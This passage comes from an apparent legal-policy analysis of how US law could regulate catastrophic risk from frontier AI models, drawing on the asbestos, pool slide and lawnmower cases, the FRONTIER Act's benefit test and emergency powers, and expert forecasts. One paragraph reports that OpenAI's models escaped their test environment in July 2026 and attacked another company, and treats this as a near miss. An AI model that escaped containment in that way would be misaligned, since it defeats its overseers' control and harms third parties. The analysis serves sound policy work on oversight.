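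This criticism was fair. The short calculation period mainly weakened EPA's own case, because asbestos cancers usually appear decades after exposure. A longer period might still not have justified every ban. If the pipe ban had saved three times as many lives at no extra cost, each life saved would still have cost $14 million to $25 million.

**Substitutes.** EPA refused to study the dangers of asbestos substitutes. Its own consultants had warned that replacement brakes might not be safe on older cars, and the additional road deaths could have cancelled out the lives saved from cancer. The most likely substitute for asbestos pipe was PVC, whose manufacture involves another carcinogen. The court expected EPA to respond once someone produced credible evidence that a substitute was harmful, but not to test every substitute.

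Part of the ban survived. A later clarification of the court's holding allowed EPA to still ban products that manufacturers had already stopped making (Environmental Law Reporter, 1992).

### From the 1991 ruling to the 2024 asbestos rule

After EPA gave up on the rule, states passed their own laws on chemical hazards and had more than 1,100 by the 2010s, according to *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023). These laws became a bargaining point in 2016, when Democrats accepted wider limits on state law in return for removing cost from the test for unreasonable risk.

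EPA used the amended law in March 2024 to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported into the United States. The rule gives some chlorine plants up to 12 years to stop using it. Industry groups challenged the rule, and the case went to the Fifth Circuit again. In June 2025 EPA said it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped that plan a few weeks later, while the case was still pending.

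The law as amended in 2016 still requires EPA to have substantial evidence of the danger, so an EPA rule could fail for the same reason the foam ban did.

### Blind cords

Cords on window blinds can strangle small children. In 2022 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) issued a rule on the cords of custom-made blinds, and the following year the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, struck it down in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. CPSC*. Many accidents had occurred, but the commission had not let the public see the incident data it relied on. The court also found errors in the commission's comparison of costs and benefits, and held that the compliance deadline was arbitrary.

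Courts also held late or withheld evidence against the regulator in the slide and asbestos cases. In the asbestos case, EPA revealed only after its hearings that it was estimating some exposures from similar activities, so manufacturers had no chance to dispute the method.

This could be a serious problem for AI regulation because much of the evidence that a model is dangerous is sensitive. A detailed account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen, for example, might help an attacker. Companies also treat many test results as trade secrets. A regulator could publish its methods and overall results and withhold the dangerous details, but developers would have grounds to object if those details decided the case.

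### A new model with no accident record

No frontier model has caused a catastrophe of the kind these laws describe, so a regulator would have no equivalent of the 77,000 mower injuries. The closest precedent is a 1974 case, described in the Fifth Circuit's pool slide decision, over the commission's attempt to restrict plastic toy mouthpieces that had never injured anyone. A federal trial court rejected the commission's evidence, a simulated bite test, because nobody had shown that the test was reliable. A laboratory test of what an AI model can do would raise the same question of reliability.

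**Frequency.** The regulator could divide the likelihood into parts that are easier to estimate. Suppose it fears that a model could help people make a nerve agent, and its experts give these ranges:

- between 0.1 and 1 serious attempts a year
- an increase of 0.2 to 2 percentage points in each attempt's chance of success because of the model
- 5,000 deaths if an attempt succeeds

Multiplying the low figures gives an expected loss of one death a year, and multiplying the high ones gives 100. At $13.7 million a death, the expected loss is between $13.7 million and $1.37 billion a year.

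The regulator can study the model's contribution by experiment. For example, it could ask two groups of volunteers to plan harmless versions of the necessary steps and give only one group the model. But results from student volunteers may not apply to determined terrorists, just as results from heavily dosed rats may not apply to people in insulated houses. The number of attempts is even harder to estimate because there have been so few attacks.

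A judge who followed the foam decision closely might reject a range this wide. One good reply is that a range starting above zero does show some danger if evidence supports the low figures, whereas the foam model could not exclude zero. Another is that the lawnmower decision allows a very small probability to count when the harm is extreme. Which reply succeeds would depend on what the regulator wanted to do. A $5 million safeguard that halved the risk would be worth having because, even on the lowest estimate, it would prevent $6.85 million of harm a year. A release ban that deprived users of $1 billion a year in benefits would be justified only if expected deaths were about 73 a year or more, which is towards the upper end of the range.

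The demand for evidence that the remedy works is probably the easiest to meet, because a developer can test a filter without waiting for a disaster. It can pay skilled people to try to get round the filter and count how often they succeed. The pool slide case suggests that two days of informal attempts would not be enough, at least if the remedy was costly.

The tests would also have to account for people who deliberately remove safeguards. Some mower owners took off shields that caught on bumps in the lawn, and manufacturers argued that these owners had chosen the risk. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument and held that the commission could plan for foreseeable misuse. The same reasoning would cover a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain to answer questions it used to refuse. The case for regulation is stronger for such a model than for mowers, because people killed by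 a nerve agent made with its help would not have chosen the risk.

A regulator that wanted to ban a model would do well to compare the ban with what milder measures would achieve, such as better filters or access only for approved users. It should also consider what people would use instead. If most of them would switch to a foreign model with weaker safeguards, the ban might do little good or even increase the danger, as unsafe replacement brakes might have done. The old TSCA required this comparison. Although SB 1047 did not, a developer's lawyers would raise the alternatives anyway.

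Near misses could supply some of the missing evidence. The escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment in July 2026 is good evidence that a model can break out and attack another company. Like the complaints about foam, it shows a real problem but not how often that problem would lead to mass deaths. Records of several such incidents, including how far each one got, would support a much better estimate. The need for such records is a strong practical argument for the reporting duties in the disclosure laws.

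These precedents concern federal agencies that write general rules. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have sued one developer at a time and would normally have had to prove that the risk was more likely than not unreasonable. Without an accident record, that would have been at least as difficult as it was for the agencies, because the side that has to prove its case usually loses when nobody knows how likely a disaster is. The current state laws avoid this problem because nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous to show that its developer broke them. The FRONTIER Act would put more of the burden on the largest developers, who would have to satisfy a verification organisation.

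### Whether the test or the analysis was at fault

Many environmental groups and members of Congress concluded from the asbestos case that the legal test was unworkable. EPA had spent ten years on a substance known to be deadly, and it still lost. These critics argued that if EPA could not ban asbestos, it could not ban any chemical. Rothschild cites an estimate that asbestos now kills more than 40,000 Americans a year. Most of those deaths result from exposure long ago, which a ban in 1989 could not have undone, but the estimate shows how many lives can be at stake while a regulator gathers evidence.

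Others thought the court had done its job. Nakayama (1992) defended the asbestos decision as a check on wasteful regulation. Cecot argues more generally that Congress gives agencies broad powers in exchange for expert analysis, and that courts should make sure agencies provide it. The lawnmower case supports this view, since the CPSC did its calculations properly and won. Losing the pool slide case did not stop the CPSC from regulating either, as it published a revised standard nine months later.

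Rothschild found through archival research that EPA lost the asbestos case mainly because it refused to count and price all the ban's benefits, and because it had spent years arguing with the White House budget office over whether another agency should deal with asbestos. In her account, EPA could have justified the ban on cost-benefit grounds with information it already had. She concludes that Democrats made a bad bargain in 2016, because they gave up state powers in exchange for removing a test that had not been the real obstacle. EPA has had many of the same difficulties since.

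The opinions mostly support her view. The judges found specific, avoidable mistakes and wrote that they would have been tempted to uphold the ban on brakes if the only dispute had been over EPA's figures. The test may still have done harm, because an agency with limited staff may reasonably give up if it must analyse every alternative for every product and can still lose on one weak point. The court sent the asbestos rule back for more work, and EPA chose not to do it.

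Besides being careful, the commission had plenty of data on mower injuries. Thousands of people were hurt every month, so it could count the injuries, put a dollar value on them and predict how many its rule would prevent. The test worked best for common, well-recorded harms and badly for a cancer that might appear 30 years later. The risk of a catastrophe that has never happened is even harder to prove, so a legislature that uses "unreasonable risk" as its standard for frontier models should expect the regulator to lose some cases in which the danger was real.

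The sample is small and somewhat skewed. Four of the five decisions come from one court, and the consumer law let a manufacturer choose whether to challenge a rule in its home circuit or in Washington. The sample also excludes rules that nobody challenged.

### Undefined terms after Loper Bright

For 40 years, federal courts accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable, even if the judges would have read the law differently. Lawyers called this Chevron deference, after the 1984 case that established it. The Supreme Court ended the practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, though they may consider the agency's view.

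In the asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit followed the old approach on a small point. TSCA did not mention a ban's effects on other countries, and EPA decided to ignore them. The court gave EPA's reading "great weight" and upheld it as rational. Today a court would have to decide whether it was the best reading.

The change matters most for general questions about what "unreasonable risk" means, such as whether a product's benefits count. Suppose Congress passed a law against unreasonable risks from AI models without defining the phrase, and the Commerce Department announced that only the danger mattered. A court would not have to defer to the department, and judges might well prefer to include cost. Cecot notes that all nine Supreme Court justices agreed in a 2015 case about power plants that "appropriate" regulation requires some attention to cost, and the same argument could be made about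 "unreasonable".

The agency would keep more freedom in applying "unreasonable risk" to particular models. The Supreme Court recognised in *Loper Bright* that Congress sometimes uses words such as "reasonable" to leave an agency room for judgment. When Congress does this, a court decides the limits of the agency's power and whether the agency explained its decision properly. It is not yet clear how much room "unreasonable risk" leaves, and judges will probably disagree.

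*Loper Bright* would have made little difference to most of these five cases, because it did not change how courts review an agency's findings of fact, and the regulators lost mainly on facts, calculations and procedure. It also applies only to federal law. California's courts already interpret state laws independently, and under SB 1047 they would have had no regulator's definition to defer to.

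Congress could avoid much of the uncertainty by stating whether benefits count, as it did for pesticides and chemicals. It could also expressly authorise an agency to define the term. The FRONTIER Act includes benefits in the definition for its verification test, but it leaves "foreseeable and material" undefined. If the bill passed and the Commerce Department decided that a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of disaster was material, a developer could ask a court to read the word differently.

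## Weighing a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk

SB 1047 left open whether a model's benefits could make its risk reasonable. The FRONTIER Act settles the question for very large developers. An independent verification organisation (IVO) would judge whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". In the US House text of the bill, this means mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both. The pesticide law contains a similar comparison, but a government agency makes it before the product goes on sale.

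This wording dates from July 2026. On 19 November, Lori Trahan announced a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act (Targeted News Service). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised bill still relies on IVOs, contains no binding federal safety standards and no longer overrides stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, who introduced the July bill, has not formally joined the new one.

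### What counts as a benefit or a risk

The July bill does not define "benefits". It refers to the benefits of a model rather than the developer's profits, so the term most naturally includes benefits to everyone who gains from the model. Suppose users value a model at $2 billion a year and pay $800 million for it. The benefit is $2 billion, less the cost of running the model. An IVO that added the developer's revenue would count the $800 million twice. Benefits to people abroad probably count too, since the definition covers models used in foreign commerce.

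If a model only helps the developer's own staff, its benefit is the value of faster research. A developer might try to count the whole value of the next model as part of that benefit.

The benefits only have to be "anticipated", so an IVO would work from forecasts that the developer would usually supply. A 1 per cent chance that a model leads to a cancer treatment worth $100 billion would add $1 billion to its expected benefits. That 1 per cent is as hard to check as the probability of a disaster, and the developer has a commercial reason to be optimistic about it.

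The risk side of the comparison is much narrower. It includes only catastrophic risk, which leaves out accidents and crimes too small or too scattered to qualify. A model might bring its users $2 billion a year and also help criminals steal $1.9 billion in thousands of separate frauds. If "benefits" means gross benefits, those losses would not count. But nothing in the definition forbids an IVO from deducting them from the benefits.

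The bill does not set a period for the comparison either, and the period can decide the result. Users may move to a better model within a year, but the danger may last much longer if the developer has let people download the weights. Suppose a model brings $100 million of benefits in its one year of use, and its weights carry an expected loss of $20 million in each of ten years. The model passes if the IVO counts only the first year but fails if it counts all ten, because the expected loss is then $200 million.

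The result also depends on what people would do without the model. If the model provides $2 billion of benefits but a rival would give the same users $1.95 billion, the new model adds only $50 million. Likewise, it adds less risk if attackers can already get similar help elsewhere. An IVO should use the same alternative for benefits and risks, because a developer would rather claim the full $2 billion of benefits while arguing that attackers have other options.

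### How a valuable model can pass without a cheap safeguard

On its face, the benefit test is a total test, because it compares all of a model's benefits with all of its catastrophic risk. It can give the opposite answer to the marginal test in the Hand formula, which considers one safeguard at a time. Suppose the earlier model's benefits are worth $2 billion a year. Its expected loss is $20 million a year, and a $5 million safeguard would halve that loss.

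| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly benefits, less the safeguard's cost | $2,000 million | $1,995 million |
| Yearly expected loss | $20 million | $10 million |
| FRONTIER Act's benefit test | Passes | Passes |
| Negligence law | Careless, because $5 million would have prevented $10 million of expected loss | Reasonable care |

Without the safeguard, the benefits are 100 times the expected loss, so an IVO that applied only the benefit test would have no reason to object.

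A model worth $2 billion a year would pass a cost-benefit test until the yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster reached 10 per cent. At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, that expected loss is equivalent to about 146 deaths a year. The acceptable expected loss rises with the model's usefulness, so a model worth $200 billion a year could pass with an expected loss equivalent to more than 14,000 deaths a year.

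The total test is stricter than the marginal test when a model is not worth much. With the $5 million safeguard in place, the developer has taken reasonable care and passes the marginal test, although an expected loss of $10 million a year remains. If users value the model at only $8 million a year, it still fails the total test. This will seldom happen under the FRONTIER Act, because the main models of very large developers are likely to be worth far more.

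A better law would combine the tests. It would require every safeguard that prevents more expected loss than it costs, and would also require the model's benefits to exceed the risk that remains.

### Whether "adequate to ensure" requires more

A lawyer arguing that the July bill requires the $5 million safeguard could start with the word "ensure". It implies confidence, so a model might fail if its benefits only probably outweigh its risk. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster at 0.1 to 1 per cent, for an expected loss of $20 million to $200 million. A model worth $100 million a year passes on the low estimate and fails on the high one. An IVO that took "ensure" seriously would use the high estimate. But a model worth $2 billion a year passes on both estimates, with or without the safeguard.

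The lawyer could also argue that the definition concerns "risk mitigation", and it would be odd if a developer could reach an acceptable level of mitigation by doing nothing. Courts try to avoid absurd results, but they usually follow a definition that Congress wrote out. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that the developer must do something, which might be less than adding every worthwhile safeguard.

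A cleverer argument is that the bill does not specify an alternative, so the IVO could compare the model with the same model plus the safeguard. Leaving out the safeguard then saves $5 million but adds $10 million of expected loss, so the benefit does not outweigh the risk. This turns the total test into the Hand formula. It is a sensible way to run an assessment, but it fits the wording of the definition poorly, because the definition refers to the benefits of the model and not to the savings from a cheaper version of it.

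An IVO might also judge a model's abilities separately. Suppose a feature that lets a model order DNA from laboratories is worth $4 million a year to users and accounts for $10 million of expected loss. The feature fails the test on its own, but it barely changes the total for a $2 billion model. The average cost per life saved similarly hid the worst parts of EPA's asbestos ban. However, the definition refers to a whole model and does not mention its parts.

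The rest of the bill favours the total test. An IVO's report must include the corrective actions it recommends as "necessary to achieve acceptable levels" of mitigation, and none is necessary if the model already passes. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would oversee the IVOs, could set minimum requirements for assessments and tell IVOs to look for worthwhile safeguards, but a developer could then argue in court that the requirement went beyond the definition. Negligence law would still require the $5 million safeguard, but a court would usually consider it only after someone had been hurt.

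### Who does the weighing

The developer makes the first judgement when it writes its framework, sets its risk thresholds and decides whether to release a model. It does not need the IVO's permission. The IVO must report on the developer's safeguards at least every six months, so a model could be on sale for months before a report covers it. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time. If an IVO decides its earlier approval no longer holds, it must report this within seven days.

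If the IVO finds the safeguards inadequate, it recommends corrections. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO has seven more days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. The developer must send the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the original assessment.

The FRONTIER Act sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or file the reports, but it has no express penalty for leaving the safeguards inadequate. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, found much the same gap in the bill's predecessor, the Great American AI Act draft. The bill does direct the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". These rules might oblige developers to fix their safeguards, but the phrase appears in a list of rules for overseeing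 IVOs, so a developer could argue that it applies only to IVOs. Bullock warned that courts have recently been sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into general language, and recommended a clear power to enforce.

The Under Secretary decides which IVOs to license. Each applicant submits a plan with its benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach the acceptable level. An IVO loses its licence if a model it has verified fails to reach that level, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. A government official would therefore also apply the benefit test, but only indirectly and usually late.

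It would be hard to prove that an IVO misjudged a model's risk. A model whose risk is far too high may still cause no disaster for years, and a disaster would not show that the IVO was wrong, since one-in-1,000 events sometimes happen.

Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs, because the bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over catastrophes involving models it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that was merely careless could lose its licence and its reputation, but would not have to pay damages.

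### The case for and against private verification

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit advocacy group, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill "leaves AI companies to perform a cost-benefit analysis" on whether to deploy a high-risk model, despite their strong incentive to release it. ARI credited the bill for letting the government halt a deployment.

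The objection is right about the decision to release, because an IVO could not veto it. It is less accurate about the weighing, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the benefit test as "the benchmark for IVO assessment". But developers below the "very large" tier would not need an IVO. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion on research and still escape the requirement to have an IVO if it had no revenue.

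King nevertheless supports the bill. He argues that technical standards in a statute would soon be outdated, while licensed specialists could change their methods as models changed. He adds that these specialists would have good reasons to be rigorous, because they would compete on reputation and could lose their licences. King traces the idea to the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023, in which the government sets the objectives and licensed private regulators compete to meet them.

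This answer works well for measuring danger but poorly for deciding how much danger to accept. Whether $2 billion of office work justifies a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of 1,460 deaths is a question of values, and experts in hacking or virology have no special authority to answer it. In the 2023 proposal, as King describes it, the government would set the objective. The FRONTIER Act also sets an objective, but leaves so much undefined that each IVO would have to make many of the important choices itself.

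Competition among IVOs could also favor lenient ones. King expects developers to avoid slow or incompetent IVOs, but the bill lets developers choose, so they may avoid strict ones too. Developers will pay the auditors that Illinois's SB 315 requires, and Bullock predicts that these auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He thinks federal rules on licensing and conflicts of interest could prevent this. The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to write such rules, and their effect will depend largely on how strict they are.

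### Minimum standards set by government

In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged the Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes how a regulator could write minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, covering weapons, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The regulator would consider developers' own practices, government testing and independent research, and could demand more than the industry normally does. It could raise the level of protection at each review but not lower it.

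The FRONTIER Act has IVOs judge both whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate. Under the blueprint, only the government would judge adequacy, though private verifiers might eventually help check whether developers follow their frameworks. Teams of examiners would supervise developers continuously, as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Developers would pay private verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, which would cap the share of a verifier's income from any one developer. If the parties disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, further development or deployment would stop until they resolved the dispute.

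A regulator with these powers could require the $5 million safeguard however much the model was worth. King's complaint about outdated statutes mostly doesn't apply to this proposal, because the regulator would write the standards and revise them on a fixed cycle. A better objection is that the blueprint gives the regulator no clear method for deciding what is adequate, beyond following the best practices that safety science supports, so officials would still have to decide how much safety was worth its cost.

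Officials might also set the standards too low. Bullock noted in July that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. ARI's rule against lowering protection would not help if the standards were weak from the start.

### Emergency orders and imminent risk

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power does not depend on the benefit test. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the bill does not mention benefits here. A model could therefore pass the benefit test and still face suspension. The procedure has four stages:

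- **Provisional order.** The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination, and the order takes effect on delivery. The developer must first have notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time. The order lasts up to 45 days.
- **Hearing.** The developer has ten days to ask for one, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
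- **Final order.** The Secretary must make a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.
- **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Before then, courts can hear only constitutional claims.

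The timetable is tight for the government as well. If the developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The burden of proof may be light, because the bill does not define "adequate evidence" and the Secretary can choose the hearing officer.

Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to ten years in prison. Orders would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But an order could not recover weights that other people had already downloaded.

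This procedure would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Bullock describes a case in which the government acted without such a procedure. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock takes no position on whether the decision was wise, but criticises the use of powers designed for other purposes and the lack of due process for the company.

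The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition is very broad, because a catastrophic risk is only the chance of a disaster. If a 0.1 per cent yearly chance is high enough to be material, a model with that chance poses a present risk, even though the disaster will probably never happen. "Imminent" would then add almost nothing. A court would probably look for evidence that the disaster itself might be close, since that is what "imminent" ordinarily means. The chemicals law is clearer, because its test is whether serious injury is likely before a final rule can prevent it.

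The choice of reading matters most when a model fails the benefit test and its developer refuses to improve it. On the narrow reading, the Secretary could do nothing until a disaster seemed close. The IVO must refer an inadequate model to the Secretary within 72 hours only if the risk is imminent, so it would have no duty to refer this one. On the literal reading, the Secretary could suspend the model immediately. A separate bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems deemed capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. A test of capability alone could cover a model that is very unlikely to cause a disaster.

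The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is discretionary, so the Secretary would be free to consider a model's benefits. A 45-day suspension of a model worth $2 billion a year to its users would cost them about $247 million if they had no substitute. On expected loss alone, the suspension would be worthwhile only if it prevented at least a 1.2 per cent chance of a $20 billion disaster during those 45 days, which is about 100 times the earlier model's risk. The bill also allows the Secretary to restrict one dangerous use, which would cost far less.

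### When a court must approve

Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge first. TechSpot reported that evaluators registered with the department would have to report a dangerous model to it within 72 hours of completing their assessment. ARI's blueprint falls between this draft and the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | When the order takes effect | When a court considers it | Evidence required |
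| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | On delivery to the developer | After a final order, which may come up to 45 days later | "Adequate evidence" at the Secretary's own hearing |
| ARI's blueprint | Immediately | After the government applies to a court, which it must do within 72 hours | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm |
| Anthropic's draft | After a judge agrees | Before the order | Evidence that persuades the judge |

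Requiring the government to go to court first protects developers from mistaken or politically motivated orders, which are a reasonable concern after the Fable 5 episode. But it delays action when delay could be most dangerous. ARI's version seems the best compromise, because the order takes effect immediately and the government has to defend it in court within days.

According to her office, Representative Sara Jacobs said the SAFE AI Act's emergency power would apply to models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". Her phrase is clearer than the FRONTIER Act's definition in requiring the danger itself to be close. Targeted News Service reported that the sponsors followed their November outline with a discussion draft on 2 December.

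The draft provides for emergency orders, but it would also let the government stop an inadequate model without waiting for an emergency. Hashim and colleagues report that models would have to meet government safety standards, that government evaluators inside the companies would test them before use, and that the commerce secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before any advanced model's release, so a developer could not sell a model while its safety was in dispute.

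Hashim and colleagues criticise the SAFE AI Act's timetable. The commerce secretary would receive the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the government would depend mainly on emergency orders.

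## Whether cost-benefit analysis suits catastrophes, and the alternatives

The Hand formula and the FRONTIER Act's benefit test both depend on the yearly probability of a disaster, which regulators struggled to prove in court. The table shows a range of probabilities for the earlier model, assuming a disaster would cost $20 billion. In every row, the $5 million safeguard halves the probability.

| Yearly probability | Expected loss | Is the $5 million safeguard worth buying? | Does a model worth $100 million a year pass the benefit test? | Does a model worth $2 billion a year pass? |
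| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001% | $200,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.01% | $2 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1% | $20 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | $200 million | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10% | $2 billion | Yes | No | Breaks even |

### How far the estimates spread

Forecasters have studied epidemics more closely than most other AI dangers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 proven forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. For an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, that increase amounts to 1,200 expected deaths, or $16.4 billion at the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical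 life. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had reached it by April 2025.

The forecasts behind these medians vary widely. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people about a similar outbreak and also got a median of 0.3 per cent. But a quarter of them answered 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter answered 1 per cent or more. For an outbreak with 100,000 deaths, the lower figure implies five expected deaths a year and the higher figure implies 1,000.

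The same forecasters predicted the result of an experiment in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. They expected 27 per cent of the novices with AI models to complete the three main tasks, against 12 per cent of those with only the internet. The actual rates were 5.2 and 6.6 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the forecasters saw the results and one another's predictions, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell to 0.2 per cent and the range of estimates narrowed. Experiments can therefore improve the estimates, but this one used models from summer 2025, which were much weaker than today's, and it could not measure how many people would attempt an attack.

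Broader surveys give higher figures. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Forecasting tournaments had produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but for disasters with around 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of expert belief, not measured frequencies.

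The mean of expert estimates can also differ greatly from the median. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment, but a mean of 16.2 per cent. An expected-loss calculation that gives every expert equal weight uses the mean, so a minority with high estimates can make the result about three times as large as one based on the median.

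None of these studies estimates the risk from one company's model, so an IVO would have to decide how much of a 0.3 per cent risk to attribute to one model among dozens.

The calculation is still useful when experts disagree. Suppose two equally credible experts put the earlier model's yearly risk at 0.01 and 1 per cent. The average is 0.505 per cent, about half the higher estimate but 50 times the lower one, and the $5 million safeguard would prevent about $50 million of expected loss. Wide disagreement therefore tends to favour cheap safeguards. The calculation is less helpful for deciding whether to release the $100 million model, which would narrowly fail the test with an expected loss of $101 million.

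In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to dangerous activities with high uncertainty, and warn that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the more basic problem that analysts cannot assign a probability to a disaster they have not thought of. It proposes that specialists write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. This would probably identify more possible disasters, but nobody could know which ones were still missing.

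### Fat tails

The calculations so far assume one size of disaster, but a real model might cause a $20 billion disaster or, less probably, a $20 trillion one. A loss on that scale is plausible, since economists have put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. The table starts with a 0.1 per cent chance of a $20 billion disaster and shows how the expected loss from larger disasters depends on how much the probability falls with each tenfold increase in size.

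| Size of disaster | Probability falls 100-fold at each step | Falls tenfold | Falls fivefold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| $200 billion | $2 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| $2 trillion | $0.2 million | $20 million | $80 million |
| $20 trillion | $0.02 million | $20 million | $160 million |
| Total | $22 million | $80 million | $300 million |

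A risk has a fat tail when the probability of a loss falls slowly as the size of the loss grows. If each tenfold increase in loss is one-fifth as likely as the last, more than half the expected loss comes from the largest disaster considered, which is also the least likely and the one people know least about.

The economist Martin Weitzman took this further in a 2009 paper on climate change, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. His argument has three premises:

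1. People have too little data to know how likely extreme outcomes are, and this uncertainty itself makes the tail fat.
2. Each further dollar of loss hurts more as people get poorer, without limit as their consumption approaches zero.
3. There is no upper limit on how bad the outcome can be.

It follows that the expected harm is infinite, so under a standard cost-benefit analysis society should give up almost anything to reduce the risk. Weitzman did not recommend this. He thought the result showed that conventional analyses of such risks depend heavily on assumptions about the extreme tail, and that economists should present them with less confidence.

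Another economist, William Nordhaus, replied that the infinite result holds only under special assumptions. The third premise is the easiest to reject, because the number of people who can die is finite. At $13.7 million each, the deaths of all 8 billion people would come to about $110,000 trillion. Agencies did not design the value of a statistical life for this purpose, and the sum leaves out everyone who would have been born later. But even with this finite loss, a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of extinction has an expected loss of $110 million, more than the yearly benefits of the $100 million model. The verdict therefore still depends on probabilities far too small to measure.

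The harm from banning a model might also have a fat tail, if the model could have helped to stop a pandemic. An analysis that counts extreme outcomes on only one side will be biased. An IVO should estimate the probability of disasters of several sizes, because considering only a typical case could miss most of the risk.

### Avoiding the worst case

Someone who cannot estimate probabilities could choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, has defended it for the narrow set of cases in which regulators cannot assign probabilities, the worst outcome would be catastrophic, and avoiding it would not cost too much.

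The worst outcome of releasing the earlier model is a $20 billion disaster, and the worst outcome of withholding it is the loss of its benefits. Maximin therefore requires withholding it, even if it is worth $2 billion a year. Sunstein's third condition makes that conclusion much less clear, because $2 billion a year is a lot to give up. The condition would be easier to meet for a model worth $8 million a year.

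Strictly applied, maximin also gives the developer no reason to buy the $5 million safeguard. A disaster remains possible with the safeguard, so the worst outcome is still a $20 billion loss, plus the $5 million spent on it. Maximin can justify measures that eliminate a danger, but not those that only make it less likely, as most AI safeguards do.

It is also unclear whether the first condition holds. Forecasts from 0.005 to 1 per cent are far apart, but hardly anyone in that group thought a major outbreak was more likely than not, so an analyst who discards the forecasts loses some information.

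The precautionary principle, a looser idea, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the principle obliges states under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though scientists do not agree on the probability. If they are right, a government could not use uncertainty to justify doing nothing, but it would still have to decide how much to do.

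### Who bears the risk and how to price a life

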